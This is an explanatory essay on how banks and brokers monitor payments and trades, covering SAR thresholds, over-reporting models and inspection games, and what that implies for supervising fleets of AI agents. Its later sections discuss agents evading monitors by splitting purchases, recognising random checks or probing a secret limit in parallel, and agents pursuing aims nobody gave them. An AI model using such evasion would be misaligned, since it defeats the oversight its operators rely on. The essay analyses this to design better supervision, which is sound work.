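# What Automated Compliance Monitoring in Finance Teaches About Supervising AI Agents

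## How financial firms are monitored, and what supervising AI agents would involve

Automated compliance monitoring uses software to check the payments, orders and messages that pass through financial firms for signs of crime. Its two main branches are transaction monitoring and trade surveillance. Transaction monitoring checks customers' payments for money laundering (making the proceeds of crime appear legal). Trade surveillance checks orders, trades and traders' messages for market abuse, chiefly insider dealing (trading on confidential information) and manipulation (trading that gives others a false picture of supply, demand or price). The law requires private firms to do both kinds of monitoring, and public regulators inspect how well they do it.

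The arrangement is relevant to AI because companies now run AI systems, sometimes in large numbers, that act over many steps with little human direction. Any authority that oversees these systems will have far fewer staff than there are systems. Financial regulators have worked under that constraint for decades, and how much of their experience applies to AI depends on how their monitoring works.

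### One cash deposit

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant in the United States deposits $9,400 in cash into the business's account, after two similar deposits the week before. The governing law is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), and *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes what should happen next. It is part of the manual that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the US banking regulators' joint council, publishes for bank inspectors.

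Monitoring software reads the deposit from the bank's records. Much of this software applies fixed rules. Common rules flag cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or small deposits that add up, such as repeated payments of $3,000 that reach $30,000 within 15 days. Other software uses a model, which the regulators call an "intelligent" system, to compare the customer with its own past or with similar customers. A filter that flags only activity above $10,000 a day will miss people who deliberately stay just below that figure. A model that uses only the customer's own history will treat a long-standing oddity as normal. FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing shop that keeps depositing large amounts of cash when such a business would ordinarily be withdrawing it.

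The restaurant's deposit fits the first rule, so the software raises an alert, which marks the deposit for review. An analyst then checks the account and the bank's file on the customer, which records what the business does and what activity the bank expects from it. The analyst may also search the press. Unusual activity often has an ordinary explanation, such as a property sale, an inheritance or a gift. If the analyst finds no such explanation, the alert becomes a case, and the analyst sends a write-up and a recommendation to a person or committee with authority to decide.

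The bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they may involve money laundering or other crime, that the customer designed them to evade the Act's reporting rules, or that they have no apparent lawful purpose. It does not have to establish which crime, if any, took place. It has 30 days to file after a review leads to suspicion, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That suspicion may come well after the alert. The bank must not tell the restaurant owner about the report. Federal law protects the bank from civil suits over anything it reports.

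The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that serves as the country's financial intelligence unit. It collects such reports and passes their contents to investigators. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how investigators use them. Teams drawn from several agencies review the reports filed in their area, covering all 94 federal judicial districts, and the FBI runs data analysis on every report. A report can open an investigation, but more often it adds to one that began some other way. The IRS, the US tax authority, traced about 11.7% of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 to a Bank Secrecy Act filing, while nearly 89% had at least one filing connected with the main subject.

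### One suspicious order

Trade surveillance works similarly, and the European Union's rules set out the steps most clearly. Suppose a client asks a broker in Paris to buy shares in a quiet company on Monday, and on Thursday a rival announces a bid to take it over. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires the broker to have systems that detect and report suspicious orders, and places a similar duty on the exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) requires these systems to cover completed trades and every order that a client places, changes or cancels, and to produce alerts. An exchange also needs software that can replay the order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell.

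A buy order placed on Monday looks harmless that day. A search of earlier buyers finds it only after the announcement, when the share price jumps. The Commission's rules allow for this delay. A firm that becomes suspicious because of later events must still report, and must be able to justify the time that passed.

A trained person has to examine the alert. Firms should not forward everything their software marks, because the law requires a judgement on each case. Once the broker has a reasonable suspicion, it must send a suspicious transaction and order report to its national regulator "without delay", and it may not wait to see whether more trades turn up. It must also keep its analysis for five years, even for orders it decided not to report. Those records help the firm notice a client whose trades look suspicious only when taken together, and they let an inspector check the firm's decisions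 not to report.

The exchange may have raised its own alert about the same order, and each firm involved has to decide for itself whether to report. Brokers and banks supply most of the information. The *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities authority, gives a total of 5,981 such reports for 2024. Investment firms sent 76% of everything regulators received, including other kinds of tip-off.

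### Three tiers

Both paths have the same three levels. The watched party, here the restaurant owner or the client buying shares, is at the bottom. Above it is a private monitor, a firm that the law requires to watch its own customers, staff or systems and report to the state. The regulator is at the top and spends most of its effort on the monitor rather than on the people being monitored.

Financial firms have the duty to monitor their customers mostly because they have information that a regulator would have to ask for. A bank, for example, knows what its customer does for a living. ESMA argues that regulators need to supervise how firms report because those firms can detect some of the basic facts. Under EU rules, a broker may pay an outside company to analyse its data and generate alerts, but the broker remains fully responsible and must keep enough expertise to judge the work.

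The top tier can check less than it may seem. FFIEC concedes that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, and describes the decision to file a report as "an inherently subjective judgment". Inspectors therefore concentrate on the process, including whether the bank can explain its filter settings, whether somebody independent has tested the software, and whether there are enough trained staff. In its inspection steps, FFIEC warns that a bank should not set its volume of alerts solely to suit the number of people available to read them. If a bank followed a sound process and decided against filing, inspectors should not criticise it unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This approach is sensible within its limits, but it can make it hard to tell whether a bank's good procedures are producing good results.

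The top tier may consist of several bodies. FinCEN receives the reports and writes the rules, but it has delegated inspections to the banking regulators and other agencies. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule under which banking supervisors would notify and consult it about significant actions against banks.

### Thresholds and judgement

If the restaurant owner had brought in $10,400, the bank would have filed a second kind of report, even if it suspected nothing. US financial institutions must send FinCEN a currency transaction report when cash transactions that they know to be by or for the same person total more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation; GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. Pressure to change it has grown. In July 2026, FinCEN's director said that the Treasury might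 raise the thresholds for both kinds of report, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). By September, the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that also reflect how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

A SAR has a dollar threshold too, but a bank's judgement triggers it. FinCEN's analysis, which GAO cites in its 2020 audit, found that doubling both thresholds would have removed 65% of banks' currency reports in 2018 but only 21% of their SARs.

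Threshold reports are easy to decide on and hard to dispute. Their weakness is that everyone knows the threshold, and some people split a large sum into smaller deposits to stay under it. This is called structuring, and it is itself a ground for filing a SAR, so the judgement-based report has to catch what the threshold misses. How much it catches depends on what counts as suspicion. US regulators issued guidance on this in October 2025. As NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) summarises it, a bank has to file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the currency report. Three deposits of around $9,400 give the restaurant's bank a reason to look, but do not settle whether the customer meant to evade the report.

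### Counting errors

Discussion of how well monitoring works often goes astray over one phrase. The compliance industry speaks of a "false positive rate" when it means the share of alerts that turn out to be nothing. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, uses the phrase this way when it puts the average at roughly 90% to 95%. Statisticians mean something else by it, and the two figures can differ enormously. Four terms keep them apart:

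- The **false alert share** is the share of alerts that reviewers dismiss.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent events that the software flags.
- **Missed cases** are instances of wrongdoing that raised no alert, or that a reviewer wrongly dismissed.
- The **base rate** is the share of all monitored events that really are wrongdoing.

A hypothetical bank monitors a million transactions, of which 1,000 are criminal, a base rate of 0.1%. Its software flags half of the criminal transactions and 1% of the innocent ones, and its reviewers make no mistakes.

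| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Criminal | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All | 10,490 | 989,510 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. The false alert share is 9,990 out of 10,490, or about 95%. Both describe the same software on the same day. Innocent transactions outnumber criminal ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them swamps the genuine finds. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *d* the share of wrongdoing that the software flags, then

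false alert share = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d·b*].

If nothing else changed, this bank's false positive rate would have to drop to 0.05%, or one false alert per 2,000 innocent transactions, for half of its alerts to be genuine.

The bank also can learn very little about missed cases from the false alert share. Suppose the million transactions included 5,000 crimes and the software still caught 500. The alerts would look almost the same, with about 95% of them false, but the bank would be missing 90% of the crimes instead of half. It could discover this only by examining a sample of the transactions that the software let through, or by learning about the crimes from another source.

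### AI agents in the same structure

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, with little human direction. Finance has long used automated traders, but most of them are not agents in this sense. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) contrasts conventional trading algorithms, which carry out rules that somebody wrote in advance, with agents, which would follow the market, revise their own strategies and coordinate with other agents, within objectives that human managers set. The definition also covers agents outside finance, such as one that writes software or handles a company's purchasing.

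A fleet is many AI agents running at once for one or more operators, often as copies of the same model. This matters for supervision because copies can share a flaw, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake at once, whereas problems with a bank's customers mostly arise separately and for different reasons. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats agents as market participants on shared infrastructure. In its framework, their combined effect depends on how varied the models are, how directly decisions turn into trades, how concentrated the infrastructure is and how much supervisors can see. The framework is theoretical, and Gong does not claim to have validated it as a whole.

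Applied to agents, the bottom tier would hold the agents themselves and the people who direct them. A public authority would sit at the top. The middle is harder to fill, and current law on AI leaves the question largely open. There are at least three candidates:

- The developer, which builds the model, can see requests from many customers if it runs the model on its own servers, and so might notice one pattern recurring across different companies. It may know little about what any particular task is for. If it has released the model for others to run, it may see nothing at all.
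- The deployer, which puts the agents to work, is closest to the position of a bank. It knows the task, it gave the agents their accounts and permissions, and it can keep logs of what they do. It also profits from their work and sees only its own.
- The cloud host, which rents out the computers, knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not what the agents are doing with it.

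Banks are useful monitors because payments have to pass through them, but an AI agent's activity may be spread across all three of these companies and a dozen websites, so that no single firm has the whole record.

Monitors also differ in the kind of wrongdoing they look for. Financial monitoring covers three kinds of party and treats them differently.

A criminal customer uses the firm's services for an illegal purpose and hides that purpose from the firm. The AI equivalent is a person who directs an agent to commit fraud. The monitor earns money from the customer, so its commercial interest can conflict with its legal duty.

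A disloyal employee has legitimate access and may know how the monitoring works. US banks must report criminal abuse by insiders even when the amount is under $5,000. If the suspect is the bank's president or a director, the FFIEC advises keeping the report from that person. The closest AI equivalent is an agent that uses the access its operator gave it to do something the operator does not want.

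A faulty trading algorithm sends the wrong orders because somebody wrote or tested it badly, not because of any hidden intent, and it can repeat the error very quickly. EU law requires firms that use trading algorithms to have controls against erroneous orders as well as surveillance for market abuse.

When a monitor flags an AI agent's action, the cause can be hard to identify. If an agent sends money to an unfamiliar account, its user may have told it to, it may have been pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, or it may have misread an invoice. The payment record would be the same in each case, so a monitor would need the agent's instructions and a log of its steps to tell them apart. The right response would be to report the user in the first case, withdraw the agent's access in the second, and fix the software and check every other copy in the third.

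Several kinds of evidence show how well such monitoring works, each with different weaknesses. Formal models show what incentives would do if the models' assumptions held. Counts from working systems are large and real but provide little information about missed cases, and enforcement records contain only the failures that somebody eventually caught. Experiments with AI agents are tightly controlled but take place in settings built for research, while observations of deployed agents are more realistic but harder to interpret. Combining these kinds of evidence would hide how reliable each one is, so it is better to examine them separately, starting with the formal models, before judging proposals for supervising agents.

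## Formal models of over-reporting and evasion

When the base rate of wrongdoing is low, most of a monitor's alerts can be false, and reviewing them takes a lot of time. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million events, of which one in 10,000 is wrongdoing. If it catches 95% of the bad events and flags 1% of the innocent ones, it raises 950 genuine alerts and 99,990 false ones. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 25,000 hours.

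Adding a second monitor to review the first one's alerts can help. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, it keeps about 900 genuine alerts and 1,000 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alerts are genuine. A copy of the same model may repeat the original mistakes and remove very few false alerts.

The 50 missed cases are harder to deal with because they are among 9.9 million events that raised no alert. A reviewer picking from these at random would have to read about 198,000, on average, to find one.

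This arithmetic treats everyone's behaviour as fixed. In practice, the monitor chooses how much to report, and the people it watches change their behaviour to avoid detection. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both.

### Why a bank might report everything

The "crying wolf" model comes from Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2011. It has two players, a bank and a government, and one transaction, which may or may not be money laundering. Seven quantities matter:

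- α is the chance that the transaction is laundering, before anyone has looked at it.
- δ is the precision of the bank's signal. If the bank examines the transaction, it sees a high signal with probability δ when the transaction is laundering, and a low signal with probability δ when it is innocent.
- *m* is the bank's cost of examining the transaction.
- *c* is its cost of filing a report.
- *k* sets the government's cost of investigating. Uncovering the truth with probability *I* costs *kI*².
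- ρ*h* is the harm that a successful prosecution recovers, where *h* is the total harm and ρ the recoverable share.
- *F* is the fine for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering. There is no fine for a needless report.

The bank decides whether to examine the transaction and then whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. It wants the bank to examine the transaction and report it only if the signal is high.

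A low signal occurs with probability *L* = α + δ − 2αδ. The chance of laundering is *q*₀ = α(1 − δ)/*L* after a low signal and *q*₁ = αδ/(1 − *L*) after a high one. If the bank reports only high signals, the government can work out the chance of laundering from whether a transaction is reported. Its best level of effort is then *I*₀ = *q*₀ρ*h*/2*k* for unreported transactions and *I*₁ = *q*₁ρ*h*/2*k* for reported ones.

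The fine has to be large enough to make examining worthwhile. A bank that never looks faces an expected fine of α*I*₀*F*. By looking, and reporting high signals, it avoids a share δ of that fine but pays *m*, plus *c* whenever the signal is high. It will look only if αδ*I*₀*F* is at least (1 − *L*)*c* + *m*, which gives the lower limit:

*F*\* = 2*kL*[(1 − *L*)*c* + *m*] / [α²δ(1 − δ)ρ*h*]

The fine also has to be small enough for the bank to stay silent about low signals. Silence then carries an expected fine of *q*₀*I*₀*F*, while a report costs *c*. Once the expected fine exceeds *c*, the bank reports everything it sees. The upper limit is therefore:

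*F*\*\* = 2*kcL*² / [α²(1 − δ)²ρ*h*]

A workable fine exists only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, which simplifies to:

*m* ≤ (1 − α)(2δ − 1)*c* / (1 − δ)

This condition requires reports to be expensive enough relative to monitoring, because the reporting cost is the only thing in the model that discourages needless reports.

### A worked example

Suppose α = 0.01, δ = 0.95, ρ*h* = 100,000, *k* = 10,000, *c* = 50 and *m* = 100. These figures are invented, and the currency is arbitrary. The condition allows monitoring costs of up to 891, so a workable fine exists.

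| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank does | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---:|
| Up to about 217,000 | Does not monitor | 5% |
| About 217,000 to 4.1 million | No stable choice without randomising | – |
| About 4.1 million to 35.4 million | Monitors and reports high signals | 76% |
| Above about 35.4 million | Monitors and reports everything | 5% |

(In the 2006 paper, the printed formula for the lowest of these limits lacks a factor of α that the derivation requires. The 217,000 includes it.)

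The fines are huge because the bank is so unlikely to pay one. After a low signal, the chance of laundering is about 1 in 1,900, and the government uncovers the truth about only 1 in 376 unreported transactions, so a bank that doesn't report is fined in about 1 in 708,000 cases. A fine of 35.4 million therefore gives not reporting an expected cost of 50 per transaction, the same as filing a report.

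When the fine is above the upper limit, prosecution falls back to 5%. The bank reports every transaction, which is as uninformative as reporting none, so the government can only investigate transactions at random, with a 5% chance of uncovering each one. The heavy fine is worse than no fine because the bank now spends 150 on every transaction for no benefit.

If the recoverable harm rises by 20%, the government investigates more, so failing to report becomes riskier and both limits on the fine fall by a sixth. A fine of 32 million that worked before would now cause over-reporting. Takáts therefore concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, whereas most legislators would raise them.

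A less accurate bank starts reporting everything at a lower fine. With δ = 0.90 instead of 0.95, the upper limit on fines drops from 35.4 million to about 8 million, and even under the best policy only 38% of laundering is prosecuted. The same fines could therefore suit a bank with good software but push one with poor software into reporting everything.

### Cheaper reports, fees and deterrence

The upper limit is proportional to *c*. If better software, including AI that drafts reports, halves the cost of a report to 25, the upper limit halves to 17.7 million. At a cost of 10, it is 7.1 million. The lower limit barely changes, because most of it comes from the cost of monitoring. Once a report costs less than about 5.6, no fine works, and the government's best choice in this model is to set the fine at zero and forgo monitoring.

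The simplest remedy Takáts offers is to reduce fines that exceed the upper limit. Another is a temporary safe harbour, during which a bank with a good reporting record faces no fines. The most unusual is a fee for each report. In the model, a large enough fee always works. If technology has cut the cost of a report to 5, for example, a fee of 45 restores the original incentive. The government could return the money to the industry, as long as a bank's refund did not depend on how many reports it filed.

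The paper cites US trends as evidence. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, and fines rose too. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These trends fit the model but support it only weakly, because national totals cannot separate the effect of fines from changes in prosecutors' priorities.

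A more basic reason for caution is that reports in the model are useful only for choosing what to investigate. As the IRS figures show, reports more often add to investigations that began some other way, for example when investigators search old reports for the name of someone they already suspect. A needless report about someone else does little to hinder that kind of search, so the model probably overstates the damage from extra reports.

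It also treats the amount of laundering as fixed. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), clients instead decide whether to launder money by comparing the chance that the bank reports a guilty client with the chance that it reports an innocent one. Suppose a report brings an expected penalty of 100,000, and the bank reports 80% of guilty clients and 5% of innocent ones. Laundering then adds 75,000 to a client's expected penalty. If a nervous bank reports 95% of guilty clients and 60% of innocent ones, laundering adds only 35,000. Deterrence falls by more than half, even though the bank reports a larger share of guilty clients. This result depends on the harsh assumption that a report brings the same expected penalty to innocent and guilty clients.

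In tests in Italy, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues find signs of over-reporting, but *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) finds that inspections did not just lead banks to file more poor reports.

### Would the model fit an AI developer?

Now suppose the law made a developer report suspicious behaviour by AI agents that run on its model. Whether it would cry wolf depends on several assumptions that hold fairly well for banks:

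- The authority cannot see how suspicious the monitor was. Takáts assumes that a short report cannot carry everything the bank knows. A developer could instead hand over raw logs of what the agent was told and what it did. If the authority could interpret them, it could rank the cases itself, and extra reports would waste effort without hiding the serious ones. The main reason for an upper limit on fines would be gone. Sharing logs would also expose customers' confidential data, however, and the authority would inherit the job of sorting 100,000 alerts to find 950.
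- Someone else sometimes uncovers wrongdoing that the monitor did not report. Without that risk, no fine has any effect. Police often find laundering while pursuing the crime that produced the money. An agent's misconduct may have no victim who notices it.
- Nobody can reconstruct the monitor's evidence afterwards. A bank clerk's impression of a customer fades, so the government in the model can punish only the outcome. A developer can store logs and run its monitor on them again. An authority could then ask whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available, and would not have to penalise every silence that turned out badly.
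- The monitor is an honest informant about somebody else. A developer's report may amount to an admission that its own product is faulty. If each report cost it 5,000 in lost business, the limits in the worked example would rise to about 15.7 million and 3.5 billion. The danger would then be too few reports.
- Each case stands alone. If a thousand copies of an agent share a flaw, one good description of the flaw may be worth more than a thousand reports. The developer may also be able to fix it, which changes the α that the model holds constant.

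The closest match to a bank is a company that, under threat of large fines, files short forms reporting users who direct agents to commit crimes. It would have the same reason as a bank to report too much. A developer that shares logs about its own model's failures is in a very different position.

### Checking how hard the monitor tried

Fines for missed cases punish banks for bad luck as well as poor work. *The Risk Based Approach in the New European Anti-Money Laundering Legislation* (Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro, 2008) adds a supervisor who checks the bank's effort.

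In their model, the number of useful reports equals the bank's effort plus a term for how easy the launderers are to detect. The government sees the total but not its parts. It rewards banks for useful reports, for example through a tax rebate. A bank whose launderers are easy to detect can therefore do little work, produce a mediocre number of reports and blame the launderers' sophistication.

When useful reports are few, the government may send in the supervisor. If the supervisor concludes that the criminals were easy to detect, the bank pays a fine. Let *q* be the chance that the launderers are sophisticated, *z* the cost of the supervisor, and *r* the chance, better than one half, that the supervisor judges the situation correctly. Supervision is worth having if the largest possible fine exceeds

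*qz* / [(1 − *q*)(2*r* − 1)].

Suppose *q* is one half and the supervisor costs 100,000. The fine must exceed 125,000 if the supervisor is right 90% of the time, and 500,000 if the supervisor is right only 60% of the time. More accurate supervision can therefore replace heavier fines, if the improvement does not cost too much.

A supervisor of AI developers would need enough access to tell whether a developer reports few incidents because its agents behave well or because it monitors them carelessly. This is possible in principle, since a developer can preserve both the agents' logs and its own decisions about them. Rewarding developers for useful reports is a bigger problem. A bank does not control how sophisticated criminals are, but a developer partly controls how its agents behave. If it makes them safer, it will have fewer true incidents to report, so the reward scheme would penalise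 it for the improvement.

### Random checks

The monitored party can adapt too. Inspection games model an inspector with limited resources and somebody who might break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket checks on public transport in Munich as an example.

Passengers with purely financial motives would never pay the fare if inspectors never came, and would always pay if inspectors checked everyone, but then the checks would bring in no fines. In equilibrium, the inspector checks at random, at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine, which leaves passengers indifferent between paying and dodging. The share of passengers who dodge settles at the cost of a check divided by the fine, where fines just cover the cost of inspection.

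With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors should check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% will dodge. Doubling the fare would double the checks needed but leave dodging unchanged. Doubling the fine would halve both the checks needed and the dodging.

Munich's actual check rate was close to the prediction, but fines recovered only about half the cost of the inspectors. According to Avenhaus, one reason is that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked, so the nominally random checks were not random for the passengers who mattered most.

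Inspections can also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models this by assuming that an inspection catches a violator only with some probability. If a violation earns 1,000 and the fine is 9,000, deterring a violator takes at least a 10% chance of having to pay the fine. An inspector who finds half of the violations in the cases they check must therefore check 20% of all cases. One who finds only 1 in 20 cannot deter anybody, even by checking every case.

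Timing matters when the inspector has only a few visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a fixed number of inspections spread over a longer series of periods, where the inspected party can see each visit. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use over four quarters, and a firm is considering a single violation, from which it would gain as much if undetected as it would lose if caught. The inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth.

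The inspector can follow this schedule without knowing whether the firm has already committed an undetected violation, something real inspectors rarely know. The schedule's weakness is that a firm that counts the visits knows when the last one has passed and can then violate freely for the rest of the year.

Hiding the visits reduces that problem. Avenhaus also considers a year with a thorough inspection at the end and one extra inspection earlier. If the inspected party can see the extra visit, the inspector should come halfway through the year, and a violation can last half a year before anyone finds it. If the party cannot see the visit, the expected delay falls to about 37% of a year, assuming accurate inspections. The penalty needed for deterrence falls in the same proportion.

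An inspector can gain by announcing the inspection policy while keeping individual checks unpredictable. Without a binding commitment, full compliance would tempt the inspector to save money by skipping inspections, and compliance would then break down. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits to the random schedule secures legal behaviour as long as inspections remain. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats it as a natural feature of the subject.

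Random checks therefore work even when everyone knows the odds of being checked. However, most of them fall on innocent people, and somebody has to keep paying for them when they find nothing.

If a developer has to report on its agents, the authority would naturally check a random selection of its logs, including those it did not report. The game applies to the developer if it cares about the penalty, cannot predict or alter the selection, and would probably lose if the authority looked. It is less clear that the game applies to the agents, because a fine falls on the company and an agent may have nothing that corresponds to a fare or a fine. If an agent misbehaves because of a simple fault, random checks cannot deter it, though they can still reveal the fault. If it adapts to monitoring, the checks must look like ordinary work, or the agent will recognise them as the fare dodger recognises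 the inspector.

### Published thresholds

Random inspection ignores the information the monitor already has about each case. Most monitors use that information to set a rule, and people then adjust to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which one side publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can then change their characteristics at a known cost. They do so whenever acceptance is worth more to them than that cost.

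Suppose a bank scores accounts for risk and wants to flag those that score 70 or more. Avoiding a flag is worth $2,000 to a customer, and each point off the score costs the customer $100 in extra accounts and inconvenience. If the bank publishes the threshold, it is worthwhile for every customer scoring between 70 and 90 to get just below 70. The bank then flags only customers who started at 90 or above.

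The bank can solve this by publishing a threshold of 50 instead. Customers who start at 70 or more would have to spend over $2,000 to avoid being flagged, so they do not try. Customers who start between 50 and 70 spend enough to pass, so the bank flags exactly the people it wanted to flag.

Hardt and colleagues show that a shifted threshold is the best possible rule when each position has a price and the cost of moving is the difference between two prices. They also give an efficient way to find this rule from past examples. With more complicated costs, even a nearly optimal rule can be extremely hard to compute. In their test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the adjusted rule beat a standard classifier even when people gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were wrong. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the approach to people who want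 different outcomes.

The common bank rule that flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 is a shifted threshold of this kind. It catches people who stay just under the threshold for a currency report, but misses those who make more, smaller deposits. In the model, a feature that people can change freely carries no information once they know the rule. Splitting a sum into more deposits is easy, but moving less money in total defeats the purpose, so a rule about the total over 15 days is harder to evade than a rule about each deposit.

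In the example, the shifted threshold leads harmless customers between 50 and 70 to spend up to $2,000 each to avoid suspicion, a cost that the bank's accuracy does not reflect. If they do not know that they need to adjust, the bank flags them. Most honest customers never think about monitoring rules, so in practice a shifted threshold will tend to produce more false alerts than the model predicts.

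To use this approach on AI agents, a developer would have to know roughly how hard it is for them to evade a rule. Evasion may take almost no effort, since an agent can split one purchase into a hundred in seconds or pass parts of a task to other agents. A rule would need to depend on something the agent cannot change without giving up its aim, such as the total amount spent or the final recipient. The developer would also need past examples of good and bad behaviour, and evasion would have to stay about as hard from one model to the next.

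### Secret thresholds

Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping the rule secret instead "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them by watching results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when people learn a secret rule imperfectly in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule, minus the error rate when people respond to the real rule.

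A small error in guessing a secret threshold can have large effects. Suppose the bank in the example keeps its adjusted threshold of 50 secret, and customers believe it is 52. The real and imagined rules differ only for scores between 50 and 52. But harmless customers who start anywhere between 52 and 70 now move to just under 52, and the bank flags them all. They would all have passed if the threshold had been public.

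Ghalme and colleagues prove that the people whose result changes in this way are always worse off under secrecy. In experiments with loan applications, the price of opacity could be large, and secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections. They also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors because people's wrong guesses cancelled out the rule's mistakes.

Lending is an imperfect guide to crime monitoring, though, because honest borrowers try to improve their credit scores, while honest bank customers mostly do not adjust their deposits. A secret rule therefore misleads honest borrowers, but in transaction monitoring it confuses mainly people with something to hide. This makes the case for secrecy stronger in transaction monitoring, at least until those people find out the rule.

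How quickly evaders find a monitor's limit depends on what they can observe. If the monitor blocks every payment above a secret limit between $0 and $10,000, one person can find the limit to the nearest dollar in 14 attempts by halving the range each time. A thousand agents could each try a different amount at once and find it to within about $10. If the monitor instead lets the payment through and reports it silently, they learn nothing immediately. The US ban on telling customers about suspicious activity reports has this useful effect, but the payment still goes ahead.

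A developer that relies on a secret rule therefore has to prevent its agents from seeing the results, sharing them or reading the rule. It also has to predict what the agents will guess the rule to be. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm which can anticipate people's guesses can adjust its rule to them, much as it would with a public rule. A developer might anticipate its agents' guesses by testing copies of its own model, which a bank cannot do with its customers. The test would be informative only if the copies behaved as the deployed agents do, with the same tools and the same opportunities to learn from one another.

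## Alert and report counts from working anti-money-laundering systems

Few published figures track alerts from a bank's software to an investigator. The main US set comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 of the institute's member banks about their work in 2017. The institute represents banks and wanted the results to inform changes to rules it considers outdated. The participants' assets ranged from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion, so the survey covers no small banks.

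| Stage | Number in 2017 | Proportion |
|---|---:|---|
| Alerts that the banks reviewed | About 16 million | – |
| SARs that they filed | More than 640,000 | 4% of the number of alerts |
| SARs that drew an inquiry from law enforcement | No total | Median of 4%, at banks that kept count |

The number of SARs was 4% of the number of alerts. This only approximates the share of alerts that led to a report, because analysts can combine several alerts in one SAR, and some SARs start with an employee's suspicion rather than with software.

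The 4% for follow-ups is weaker evidence. It covers only the banks that recorded inquiries from law enforcement, and it is a median, which gives a small bank the same weight as a large one. Suppose three banks file 10,000, 20,000 and 300,000 SARs, and investigators follow up 10%, 4% and 2% of them. The median is 4%, but investigators follow up only 2.4% of all the reports. Multiplying the survey's two percentages therefore does not show that one alert in 625 interests the police.

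The same banks filed more than 5.2 million currency transaction reports, and investigators inquired about an average of 0.44% of them. If both follow-up rates held at all 19 banks, investigators would have made about 23,000 inquiries about currency reports and 26,000 about SARs. A currency report requires no judgement and costs much less to produce, so its low follow-up rate does not make it poor value. The same could be true of automatic reports on AI agents, such as a notice whenever an agent spends more than a set sum.

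The banks also classed about 2.36 million customers as high risk. At the median bank, roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR and 0.3% of an inquiry.

### Where the 90% to 95% figure comes from

The survey's totals are consistent with the Columbia white paper's figure, often repeated in the industry, that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. The evidence for that figure is thin. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), funded and published by the research arm of the payments network Swift, gives a wider range of 70% to 95%. Its published sources for that range are four papers by the consultancies EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey, one of them from 2010. None is an official statistic, and all four firms sell advice to banks.

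Redhead, who used to work on financial crime at HSBC, also held 63 interviews with people in banking, regulation, law enforcement and related fields. They most often estimated that 80% to 90% of alerts were false, and most thought between 2% and 10% led to a report. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because an analyst can also refer an unusual customer to the team that keeps the bank's customer files. The interviews give some support to the consultancies' numbers, though people in the same industry may have picked up their estimates from one another.

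An average also hides large differences between kinds of business. In the EY survey that Redhead cites, 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a report, compared with 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. A bank could improve its overall figure just by taking on more retail customers. An overall figure for AI agents would have the same problem if it combined agents that write code with agents that pay invoices.

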